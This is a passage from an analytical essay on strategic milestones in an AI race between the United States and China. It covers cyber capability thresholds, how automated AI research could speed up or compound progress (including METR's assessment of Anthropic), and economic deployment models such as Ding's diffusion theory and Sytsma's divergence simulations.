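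A cyber threshold meets one of the four tests for a decisive milestone better than the first atomic explosion did, because the leader can have the capability at scale almost immediately. But so far models have shown that they can break into software and weakly defended networks, which is far from being able to disarm or coerce a nuclear state. The follower can cancel much of the advantage by reaching the threshold within a year, or sooner by fixing the flaws in its own systems.

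Rivals can see some models cross the threshold but not others. AISI publishes its results, and OpenAI announced its own crossing. But unlike the Soviet bomb test, a model used only internally leaves nothing for a rival to detect, so a government might learn of its rival's new ability only from an attack.

Further gains also matter a great deal. A few months of work on Mythos Preview doubled its success rate on "The Last Ones", and by September Astra was breaking hardened software. A higher threshold soon follows each one, so the first country past any of them holds a temporary advantage that it must keep renewing. The exception would be an ability that helps its holder reach the next threshold sooner, as the ability to do AI research might.

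## The automation of AI research

A laboratory whose models can do AI research may get its next model sooner, and a rival that started only months behind could then fall further behind each month. The mathematician I. J. Good described the extreme case in 1965. He argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, an essay in the *Situational Awareness* series, suggests that automated researchers could make ten years of algorithmic progress in one year or less. Many people in the industry now call this process recursive self-improvement.

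### Three stages of automation

People use "the automation of AI research" to mean any of three stages, which may be years apart. Anthropic has reached the earliest, AI coding, in which AI systems write most of a laboratory's code. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company published in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic's research did not become five times faster, because people still had to review the code, and according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, that review became the new bottleneck.

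The forecasting group AI Futures uses a stricter milestone for this stage, the "automated coder". A company reaches it when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

In the next stage, directed research, people choose the questions and AI systems carry out tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached this stage, which it calls an "automated research intern". It aims to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

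In autonomous research, AI systems would choose the questions, run the experiments and train their own successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "closing the loop" and gives the date only as "20XX?". Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, gives a 60 percent chance that an AI system will be able to do it by the end of 2028. OpenAI's target for March 2028 is more modest, because its automated researcher would still work under human supervision. Besides programming, full autonomy requires finding new training data, scaling up small prototypes and checking that the finished model is safe. An AI system that designs good algorithms may still be bad at some of this work, such as negotiating for a collection of undigitised scientific papers.

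Research speed is a better candidate for the decisive milestone than autonomy, because a rival suffers from the leader's speed, whoever does the work. Autonomy seems decisive because people no longer set the pace, but a laboratory with no people in the loop could still be slow because it lacks chips, and one where people still make the main decisions could in principle run at four times its old pace. Anthropic's safety policy accordingly sets a threshold for speed. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and can plausibly attribute the difference to AI.

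### What a fourfold speed-up does to a lead

In a hypothetical race, two rivals improve at the same pace, with the leader six months ahead. The leader automates its research and begins to progress four times as fast. The follower continues at the old pace and automates six months later. In those six months, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 6 × 4 = 24 months at the old pace.

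From then on, both advance at four times the old pace. The follower is 24 months behind at the old pace, so it now needs 24 ÷ 4 = 6 months to reach the leader's present level. The lead is still six months, but the capability gap is four times larger. If the old pace was 14 points a year on Epoch's index, the gap has grown from 7 points to 28.

Anthropic's recent history shows how much an AI company can progress in 24 months. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Claude was a chatbot in late 2023 that couldn't look at a photo or look anything up online. By late 2025, Anthropic said Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours and build a whole messaging app.

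The result changes if the speed-up grows with capability. If it doubles after every 24 months of progress, the leader's first 24 months of progress take six months, the next 24 take three, and the 24 after that take six weeks. The gap then keeps widening even after the follower has automated. At this rate the leader would make unlimited progress within a year of automating, which is impossible, so some limit must stop the doubling.

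Even when AI research is automated, a six-month lead stays at six months while progress accelerates, because the follower passes through the same levels at the same speeds six months later. The capability gap widens during this period because progress compounds. The lead in time grows only if the follower speeds up less than the leader, perhaps because it has fewer chips, or if the leader uses its advantage to hold the follower back.

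Drafting reduces the lead. If the leader's published models and methods let the follower make its last six months of progress before automation in three months, the lead shrinks to three months, and the leader has made only 12 months' worth of progress at the faster pace when the follower automates.

| Case | Gap when the follower automates | Gap three months later | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both gain a fourfold speed-up | 24 months of old progress | 24 | 6 months |
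| The speed-up doubles after every 24 months of progress | 24 | 36 | 6 months |
| The follower gains only a twofold speed-up | 24 | 30 | 12 months and growing |
| The follower drafts and automates after three months | 12 | 12 | 3 months |

Automating AI research can decide a race only if it speeds up research a lot and the leader keeps that advantage long enough to matter. If the speed-up also compounds, a short head start could be worth much more.

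### How large the speed-up is

A laboratory speeds up less than its fastest tasks do. If AI speeds up a share f of the research process by a factor a, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process runs

S = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/a)

times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, which engineers first applied to computers. If AI makes half the work 12 times faster, S is only about 1.85. For S to reach four, AI has to take over at least three-quarters of the work, even if it does its share instantly.

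OpenAI reports heavy use of AI in its research. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation ran AI agents for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, the agents ran for less total time than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI output a day at OpenAI's public prices. But OpenAI does not expect overall progress to grow as fast as this usage. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and over six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

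In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, draws a sceptical conclusion from the same data. He points out that even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help only 86 percent of the time. He estimates that they succeeded alone 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and sees little change by July. Based on benchmark scores, one would expect them to succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about four hours, 16 times longer. He concedes that the two sets of tasks differ.

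Naam's comparison is good evidence that autonomous research is some way off, but weaker evidence about the speed-up, because an agent can save time without being autonomous. An agent that works for six hours and needs ten minutes of correction still saves its user most of a day.

Naam notes that a chart Anthropic released shows AI models collaborating on or leading more than 90 percent of the company's research and development tasks and completing none autonomously. We can't tell from that share how much AI speeds up research without also knowing how long the tasks used to take and whether other work had to wait for them.

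The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on its own version of Epoch's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as before, but could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

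METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that the use of AI accounted for about 80 percent of it. On a simple reading, 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast.

The result depends on choices in the analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks were treated, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other laboratories. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later acceleration. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement, particularly on the 80 percent figure.

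Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures in informal polls. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that those with access to the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. The answers could still be consistent with the twofold estimate because, by Amdahl's law, a twelvefold gain on about half the research process would make the whole process a little less than twice as fast.

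A twofold speed-up is much smaller than the fourfold one in the example. A laboratory with a twofold speed-up for six months, while its rival had none, would make 12 months of progress, and the gap would double. In practice the rival would probably have coding agents too, so the leader's advantage would be smaller.

### Whether the speed-up compounds

An intelligence explosion requires each improvement in the models to speed up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement. A laboratory that doubles its pace once and stays there does not meet this condition.

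Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, consider whether software progress alone could accelerate while the amount of hardware stays constant. Much depends on a quantity they call r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. If AI does all the research, twice the software efficiency buys roughly twice as much research on the same chips. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

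2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is 2, each doubling takes about 71 percent as long as the last, and progress accelerates. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is one half, each takes twice as long as the last, and progress fades even though no human slows it down.

Good's argument leaves out the possibility that each AI system could design a better successor but take longer to do it than the system before. Acceleration on constant hardware matters to a race because a country could achieve it without building or importing anything new, so restrictions on its future chip purchases would not stop it.

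Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply similar reasoning to the present, when people and AI do research together. They combine three estimates. The first is that 1 percent more research effort eventually yields about 1 percent more software efficiency, since both have roughly tripled each year. The second is that a 1 percent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points on Epoch's index. The third is how much each extra point raises research productivity.

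If a one-point gain in a model's score raises research productivity by x percent, the loop returns another 0.065x points. The loop sustains itself when each point leads to at least one more, which requires x to be at least about 15. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching to the newer model would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

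The actual gain appears to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable benefit. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in their own productivity. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 4^(1/16) = 1.09, or 9 percent per point. At that rate, each point gained leads to only about 0.6 points more in the next round of the loop. The loop still amplifies progress, but each round adds less than the one before, so an extra point eventually leads to about 2.4 points in total.

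Naam thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, while the 9 percent figure suggests that about 1.7 times would be enough. The difference is partly due to the fourfold gain, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely an overestimate. They also stress that the return is rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

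In its November assessment, which is newer than either calculation, METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this finding because it had changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times during the work. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. One year of faster progress can show that a laboratory has sped up, but it is too short a record to show whether the acceleration is compounding, with each gain producing a larger one.

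Economists have found some evidence against an intelligence explosion. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has cost more research money than the last and conclude that new ideas are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel answers that AI went very quickly from failing at basic arithmetic to solving famous problems in mathematics, and that AI research, like mathematics, rewards persistence.

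Unlike most mathematicians, AI researchers have to test their ideas on expensive chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. An automated laboratory with enough chips for ten experiments a day can run only ten, even if it generates a hundred good ones. Choosing the ten more carefully would help, but many improvements to algorithms seem to be useful mainly at large scale, and testing those properly takes more computing power as models grow.

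Some improvements also have a limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, no researcher can make it more than twice as efficient. AI may be best at this kind of optimization because it is easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the parts that AI can't improve hold it back.

An acceleration could also be narrow. AI systems might become far better at coding, mathematics and algorithm design without improving as much at work whose results are hard to check. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that getting good at most things takes practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need for it. Simulation wouldn't supply this data, because automated researchers could not judge success at tasks they do not yet understand. If this is right, a leader whose research runs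 four times faster might gain a huge advantage in writing software attacks and a much smaller one in running an army's supply lines.

### Whether the leader can keep it

More than one American firm seems to have the speed-up. Anthropic and OpenAI both report that AI has sped up their research, and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick as seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement" at Google. If the lead among American firms stays at about seven weeks, a fourfold speed-up would turn it into 28 weeks of progress at the old pace. That would be a large gap in a market, but the leader would have only about seven weeks to exploit it.

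Rivals can copy automation methods as they copy other methods. Anthropic said it made removals from METR's report to take out confidential information that could accelerate other developers. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, gives commercial sensitivity and the risk of "handing out a roadmap" as reasons. These concerns suggest that the speed-up comes at least partly from methods rivals could copy, and not only from having the best model.

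Rivals may find it harder to copy the leader here than when its models are on public sale. The Indian Express reports that the gains METR described came from unreleased models, which Anthropic had been building over the previous six months. Rivals can't distill these models, so they would have to steal the weights or learn from departing staff.

Little is known publicly about research automation in Chinese laboratories. Naam mentions that Alibaba has made "strong claims" about a more autonomous kind of self-improvement, but he does not regard them as clear evidence. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, so outsiders cannot calculate an American lead for this milestone. A guess based on model quality alone would be six or seven months, the same as the general lead. The lead could be longer, because running thousands of research agents takes chips as well as a good model, and IFP estimates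 that American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. A Chinese firm with an equally good model might get a smaller speed-up from it, and the lead would grow, as in the third row of the table.

American firms may choose to develop AI more slowly than they could. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic also bars any new model that advances the frontier from working on future models for 14 days, except on safety. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Older models could continue to do research during such a wait, so progress would compound more slowly but not stop. But six weeks is almost a quarter of a six-month lead, and a law that bound only American firms would give Chinese firms time to catch up.

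Restricting one model may also slow a laboratory less than expected. When OpenAI tightened the rules for its Astra model in August 2026, the number of chips working on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent within a week in the training workloads the company analysed. But other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity.

### Whether a rival could tell

Anthropic had trouble dating its threshold for doubled progress. In its August risk report, it said it did not believe its models had reached that threshold. METR later examined the question with inside access and, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), called it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for doubled progress.

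According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic wrote on 9 November that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's progress. But even for a company with all the data, the possible dates for meeting the threshold range from July to some point in the future.

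A rival government would have much less evidence. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same point about METR's data in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He notes that the data on public models alone could mean that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. Satellite images can show a new data centre, but not whether its chips are running a laboratory's experiments or answering customers' questions.

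A government that took every company's claim of fast progress at face value might also wrongly believe that its rival had passed the milestone, much as Americans once believed in a missile gap. Firms that are raising money have reason to advertise such progress, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR published its findings.

Research automation is less visible than the first atomic test and probably less so than deliverable parity, since missile silos stay in view. It gives its holder no direct power over a rival, because a laboratory that does research faster has no new means of coercion until the research produces one. The indirect effect could be very large if the speed-up reaches fourfold or more and extends beyond easily checked tasks, but the evidence so far supports about a twofold speed-up, on tasks that are easy to check.

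Whether the follower can cancel the leader's advantage depends on how soon it automates AI research and whether it has the chips to benefit equally. At least until progress reaches some limit, further gains would matter more after this milestone than before it, the opposite of what happened with deliverable parity. If there is such a limit, the follower can reach it too. If both sped up equally and the leader was six months ahead, it would have about six months to turn much better models into wealth, weapons or security before the follower had models as good.

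## Large-scale economic deployment

A better model makes a country richer only when farms, factories, hospitals and offices use it. That can take years, and the country that builds the best model may not be the first to use AI widely. Deployment, meaning productive use across an economy, is therefore a separate milestone. Economists know more about it than about the earlier milestones, because they can study how older technologies spread.

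### Inventing first or spreading widest

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that wide use has mattered more than early invention in deciding which great power led the world economy. His theory concerns general-purpose technologies, such as steam power, electricity and computers, which keep improving for a long time, have uses in nearly every industry, and combine well with other new technologies.

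Ding argues mainly against the leading-sector theory, which holds that a country rises by dominating the most important new industry while that industry is young. The country has a near-monopoly for a time, and the profits help it outgrow its rivals. Germany's chemical industry in the late nineteenth century is the usual example. If this theory is right, an early lead matters most, which today would mean a lead in making AI models.

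Ding expects the gains to come later and to be spread more widely. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding* (2024), he explains that technologies have an impact only when they reach potential users, and that a general-purpose technology has potential users in almost every sector. Adapting it to each industry takes decades and many competent engineers. Ding calls the schools and training that produce these engineers "skill infrastructure". Mechanics' institutes provided it through evening lectures in the First Industrial Revolution, and universities later did so through computer science degrees. On his account, Germany had the star chemists, but the United States overtook Britain after spreading machine tools and basic chemical processes through many industries.

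*National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (Ding, 2023), testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee, cites an estimate that 93 percent of productivity growth in rich countries comes from knowledge that originated abroad. It also cites a study in which research spending and patents tracked later productivity less well than efforts to spread information about new products and methods. Both findings suggest that a country can benefit greatly from inventions it did not make, but they don't show how much the inventing country gains in the meantime.

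Ding limits what his theory covers. On a podcast from ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, he said he asks how technology, if it drove Britain's rise, made Britain the leader in productivity, a much narrower question than why Britain became a great power. He told the Senate that his argument is less relevant to other ways AI could affect national security, and that early innovation may rightly take priority in judging prestige, control of supply chains and military power. Anyone who uses his theory to predict who will win an AI race must also argue that economic growth decides the race.

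### Japan and the computer

Japan is the best test of the two theories because they predict different outcomes for it. By the 1980s Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and led in several other fast-growing industries. The leading-sector theory implied that Japan would overtake the United States as the world's economic leader, and many Americans feared it would.

Computers spread faster and further through the American economy than through the Japanese one, where they did little to change service industries. Ding credits American universities and training programs, which produced a broad base of people able to apply computing in ordinary businesses. The microprocessor went on sale in 1971, but in 1987 the economist Robert Solow could still remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the American productivity boom came only in the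 1990s.

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply from Ding, offers other explanations. David Kang thinks Japan was too small. He gives the populations in the 1990s as 130 million Japanese and 350 million Americans, so Japan would have needed three times the American income per head to match the American economy. His American figure is too high, since the United States had about 250 million people in 1990, but Japan would still have needed nearly twice the American income. Kang also blames a complacent political culture that put off reform. He finds Japan's growth of less than 1 percent a year between 1990 and 2019 more telling than any difference in the spread of technology.

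Ding replies that Japan was a serious challenger regardless of its population. He puts its income per head at about 85 percent of the American level at its peak, and its total output at 71 percent. Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so both figures can't be right at the same prices. They presumably come from different price measures, but Japan was a strong rival by either one.

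The Japanese case counts against the leading-sector theory, since Japan had the industries but did not take the lead. It is weaker support for Ding's own explanation, because a country whose economy stagnates for thirty years will probably also be slow to invest in computers. The slow spread of computing could therefore be partly a result of the stagnation.

Daniel Drezner makes three objections to using Ding's theory for forecasts. Nobody can be sure which technologies will prove to be general-purpose. The lag is so long that a change in power is under way decades before anyone sees it. The theory also leaves out politics, though people who lose out from a technology's spread may try to stop it. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen add that Ding never specifies which educational institutions work, except by looking at where the technology spread. Ding accepts that he has not specified them. On Drezner's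 first point, Ding notes that researchers can estimate how general a technology is from the range of patents that mention it.

Wei and Solingen raise the hardest objection to applying the theory to AI. If good skill infrastructure is recognizable only by its results, nobody can use the theory to tell in advance whether the United States or China has it. They also ask whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it replaces workers quickly and might help spread itself. In Ding's account, a technology takes decades to spread largely because people need time to learn and reorganize. An AI system that could install itself in a firm, learn the firm's procedures and do the work would remove much of that delay.

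### How far AI has spread

In his 2023 testimony, Ding concluded that China had a "diffusion deficit", meaning that it was much better at producing new technology than at spreading it. He divided the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index into those that measure innovation and those that measure diffusion. China's average world rank was 13.8 on the innovation indicators and 47.2 on the diffusion indicators, compared with 11.9 and 26.9 for the United States. In 2018, more than 85 percent of American firms used cloud computing, over twice the Chinese rate. China had 29 universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, while the United States had 159.

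Those figures describe how ready each economy was to use AI before most people had tried a chatbot. Direct measures of use have appeared since then, and the leader depends on whether one compares the share of people using AI or the number of users. Microsoft estimated that 26.3 percent of working-age Americans and 15.4 percent of working-age Chinese used AI in the first half of 2025. But China has about 975 million working-age people and the United States about 217 million, so China had roughly 150 million users to America's 57 million, or 2.6 times as many.

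A rough calculation turns these gaps into time. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few non-users remain. On the commonest version of this curve, going from a share b of the population to a larger share a takes

[ln(a ÷ (1 − a)) − ln(b ÷ (1 − b))] ÷ k years

where k sets the pace. Sytsma, whose RAND model the report comes to below, notes that smartphones took four years to go from 10 to 50 percent of the population, which makes k about 0.55. At that pace China would need about 15 months to go from 15.4 to 26.3 percent. By number of users, China would have passed the American total about two years before the United States did.

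| Milestone | United States | China | Rough lead at the smartphone pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of working-age people using AI | 26.3% | 15.4% | United States, 15 months |
| Number of working-age users | 57 million | 150 million | China, 2 years |

If AI spreads twice as fast as smartphones did, both leads are half as long. The sign stays the same either way.

Kang and Ding disagree about whether total output is enough or output per head also matters. Kang points out that China has four times as many people as the United States, so it could match the American economy with a quarter of the income per head. Ding answers that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and cites Michael Beckley's measure, which multiplies total output by output per head. If two countries have equal output but one needs four times as many people to produce it, that country gets a quarter of the other's score.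 The measure favors the smaller population because a large one also has to be fed, housed and policed.

AI use per head better indicates how much more a typical worker can produce, while total use better indicates how much an AI company can learn from its customers and how much income it can put into its next model. Neither measure distinguishes someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe from a firm that has rebuilt its accounts department around AI agents.

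The definition of a user makes almost as much difference. Microsoft bases its estimate on use of its own products, adjusted for differences in devices and internet access, so the estimate could easily be off in a country where most people use Chinese apps on their phones. The China Internet Network Information Center, an official body, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5 percent of the population. That share is higher than Microsoft's figure for the United States, which would put China ahead per head as well. But an American survey published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that 54.6 percent of adults under 65 had used generative AI by August 2025. In both countries, surveys give more than twice Microsoft's figure, and the United States still leads per head when the methods are similar.

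The share of firms that report using AI depends just as much on how the question is worded. Until late 2025, the US Census Bureau asked businesses whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and about a tenth said yes. When it began asking about use in any business function, the share rose to more than a sixth, mostly because of the new wording. Anyone comparing American and Chinese firms would need to know that both surveys had asked the same question.

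China's government has set targets for AI use, which suggests that it has accepted Ding's argument or reached the same view independently. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. These targets are very ambitious if AI must do useful work in most firms, but much less so if a phone with a built-in assistant counts. Victor Seow, another of the reviewers in Drezner and colleagues, raises this problem for Ding's theory in general, asking what counts as successful uptake and by whose measure. Officials who must report progress towards a target have a reason to choose a generous measure.

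### When a lead feeds on itself

Most of the technologies in Ding's history eventually reached every rich country. Early users grew faster for a few decades, and then others caught up. A deployment lead would matter much more if it grew by itself, and Sytsma built his model to find out when that would happen.

He calls the result a decisive economic advantage, meaning a lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance. Whether a lead qualifies depends on whether it keeps growing, not on its current size.

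The model tracks three gaps between two blocs of countries. The technology gap is the difference in how productive each unit of work is. The deployment gap is the difference in how much AI labor each bloc uses per person. The hardware gap is the difference in the chips, data centers and electricity available to run that AI. Sytsma measures the gaps in natural logarithms, so a gap of 0.69 means the leader has twice as much as the follower, and a gap of 4.6 means 100 times as much.

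At the start, the leader gets a head start of between three and 24 months, during which all three gaps grow for outside reasons. The advantage then fades, and the gaps develop according to these rules:

- yearly change in the technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap
- yearly change in the deployment gap = λz × deployment gap + ρ × technology gap − a penalty if hardware is short
- yearly change in the hardware gap = λh × hardware gap + μ × income gap

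The three λ terms are the rates at which each gap would grow or shrink if left alone. Normally they are negative and the gaps shrink, because followers copy technology, markets fill up and rivals build their own data centers. If λx is −0.14, for example, the technology gap halves in about five years. Sytsma also allows λx to be positive, in which case the technology gap widens by itself, as it would if better AI sped up AI research by more and more.

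The other parameters link the gaps. β measures learning by doing, in which wider use produces data and experience that improve the technology. ρ measures the reverse effect, in which better AI is more reliable and cheaper to use, so more firms adopt it. μ measures how much of a higher income goes into more hardware. In the simplest version, where hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly, the income gap equals the technology gap plus the deployment gap.

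A lead can now grow even if both technology and deployment gaps would close on their own. Suppose the deployment gap stays at 1. Learning then holds up a technology gap of β ÷ |λx|, the size at which learning adds as much each year as copying removes. A technology gap of that size supports a deployment gap of βρ ÷ (λxλz). If the answer is more than 1, the deployment gap comes back larger than it started, and the whole lead grows. So the condition for what Sytsma calls the development flywheel is

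βρ > λxλz

The left side of the condition contains the two links between use and quality, and the right side contains copying and market saturation. The condition does not require AI systems to do AI research.

When hardware is short, a bloc can deploy only as much AI as its data centers can run. That cuts the direct link from better technology to wider use. But the leader can still spend its extra income on more data centers, deploy more AI in them, learn from it and earn more. The lead grows through this loop if

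βμ > λx(λh + μ)

In this model, a shortage of chips can help the leader stay ahead, because the leader can afford more of them. It might also hold the leader back and give the follower time.

### Two cases worked through

Sytsma illustrates the conditions with a few invented scenarios. In the "scaling wall", AI progress has stalled, gaps close fast and developers learn little from use. In the "development flywheel", gaps also close fast, but use and quality reinforce each other very strongly. Both scenarios assume that a unit of AI labor is about as productive as a human worker and that the leader has a six-month head start.

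| | Scaling wall | Development flywheel |
|---|---|---|
| λx, λz and λh (how fast each gap closes) | −0.25 | −0.20 |
| β (use improves technology) | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| ρ (better technology widens use) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| μ (income buys hardware) | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Flywheel: βρ against λxλz | 0.005 < 0.0625 | 0.81 > 0.04 |
| Reinvestment: βμ against λx(λh + μ) | 0.0005 < 0.06 | 0.09 > 0.02 |

At the scaling wall, the forces that widen the lead are less than a tenth as strong as those that close it. Solving the equations shows that the gaps halve every three to four years, so a six-month head start almost disappears after 20 years.

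In the flywheel case, the widening forces are 20 times as strong as the closing ones. With unlimited hardware, the gaps would roughly double every year. The gaps are logarithms, so doubling one squares the ratio between leader and follower. A leader who starts with twice the follower's income would have four times the follower's income after a year and 16 times after two. No economy could deploy AI at that rate for long, and the leader soon runs out of hardware. Growth then depends on the reinvestment loop, and the gaps take about four and a half years to double. The hardware limit slows the divergence but does not stop it, because the reinvestment condition still holds.

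Everything here depends on β and ρ, about which the least is known. Sytsma lets both vary from 0 to 1 and says there is no empirical precedent for either. A β of 0.9 would mean that a country using AI 10 percent more intensively than its rival improves its technology relative to the rival's by about 9 percent a year from that experience alone. AI companies do learn from their users, but they sell many leading models in dozens of countries, so a company can gain experience from customers outside its own bloc. A follower that distills the leader's models also gets some of the benefit.

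### What the simulations found

Since nobody knows the true values, Sytsma ran the model with numbers drawn at random from wide ranges. He did 500 runs for each of eight combinations of head start and investment speed, 4,000 in total, and looked at the gap in income per person after 20 years.

| Head start | Converged, fast investment | Converged, slow investment | 100-fold gap, fast investment | 100-fold gap, slow investment |
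|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 23.6% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 22.2% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 20.0% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 20.2% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

The length of the head start made almost no difference to whether a lead closed. Between 20 and 24 percent of runs converged, whether the leader had three months or two years. The two conditions contain no term for the head start, so a lead of any length fades if the closing forces are stronger and grows if the widening forces are stronger. A longer head start only made very large gaps appear sooner, so more runs reached one within 20 years.

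If two economies start with equal incomes, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points faster per year to have a hundred times the follower's income after 20 years. If the leader then spent a tenth of its income on hardware each year, it would be spending ten times the follower's entire income.

The remaining runs, between 16 and 38 percent depending on the row, diverged without reaching that level. Sytsma counts them all as decisive economic advantages, but he reports in a footnote that the leader's income in these runs was on average only 30 percent higher than the rival's after 20 years. A rival with about three-quarters of the leader's income is still a serious competitor, even if the gap is growing.

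Self-reinforcing technology accounts for most of the extreme results. Of the 2,024 runs with a hundredfold gap, 1,942, or 96 percent, had a positive λx. The reinvestment loop was the main cause in another 80. The development flywheel alone produced two, because leaders nearly always ran short of hardware before it could open a gap that large. In the model, deployment can therefore produce a lasting lead without an intelligence explosion, but in most of the extreme cases it spreads and multiplies an advantage that comes from research.

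### Why the shares are not probabilities

Sytsma warns that the results are not forecasts, so they should not be read as a four-in-five chance that an AI lead becomes permanent. The share of runs that diverge depends partly on the ranges he chose. He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. Five-eighths of that range is positive, and within his other ranges a positive λx always makes the gaps diverge. More than 60 percent of the runs were therefore bound to diverge, whatever the other values were.

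About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx. Based on the published counts, roughly 78 percent of these (1,942) reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent (82) of the other 1,500 or so. More than half of the runs in the second group converged. A reader who thinks a positive λx is less likely can give the first group less weight.

| Chance that λx is positive | Leads that close | Leads that reach 100-fold in 20 years |
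|---|---|---|
| 62.5% (Sytsma's range) | 21% | 51% |
| 10% | 51% | 13% |
| 0% | 56% | 5% |

A reader who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that technology is self-reinforcing would therefore expect about half of all leads to close. This estimate still uses Sytsma's uniform draws for all the other parameters, including β and ρ.

The upper limit of 0.50 is itself doubtful. Sytsma takes it from estimates that automated research could make software progress three to six times as fast. He picks four times, supposes that half of software progress matters for the wider economy, and supposes that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. With software improving at a logarithmic rate of 1.4 a year, this gives

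0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

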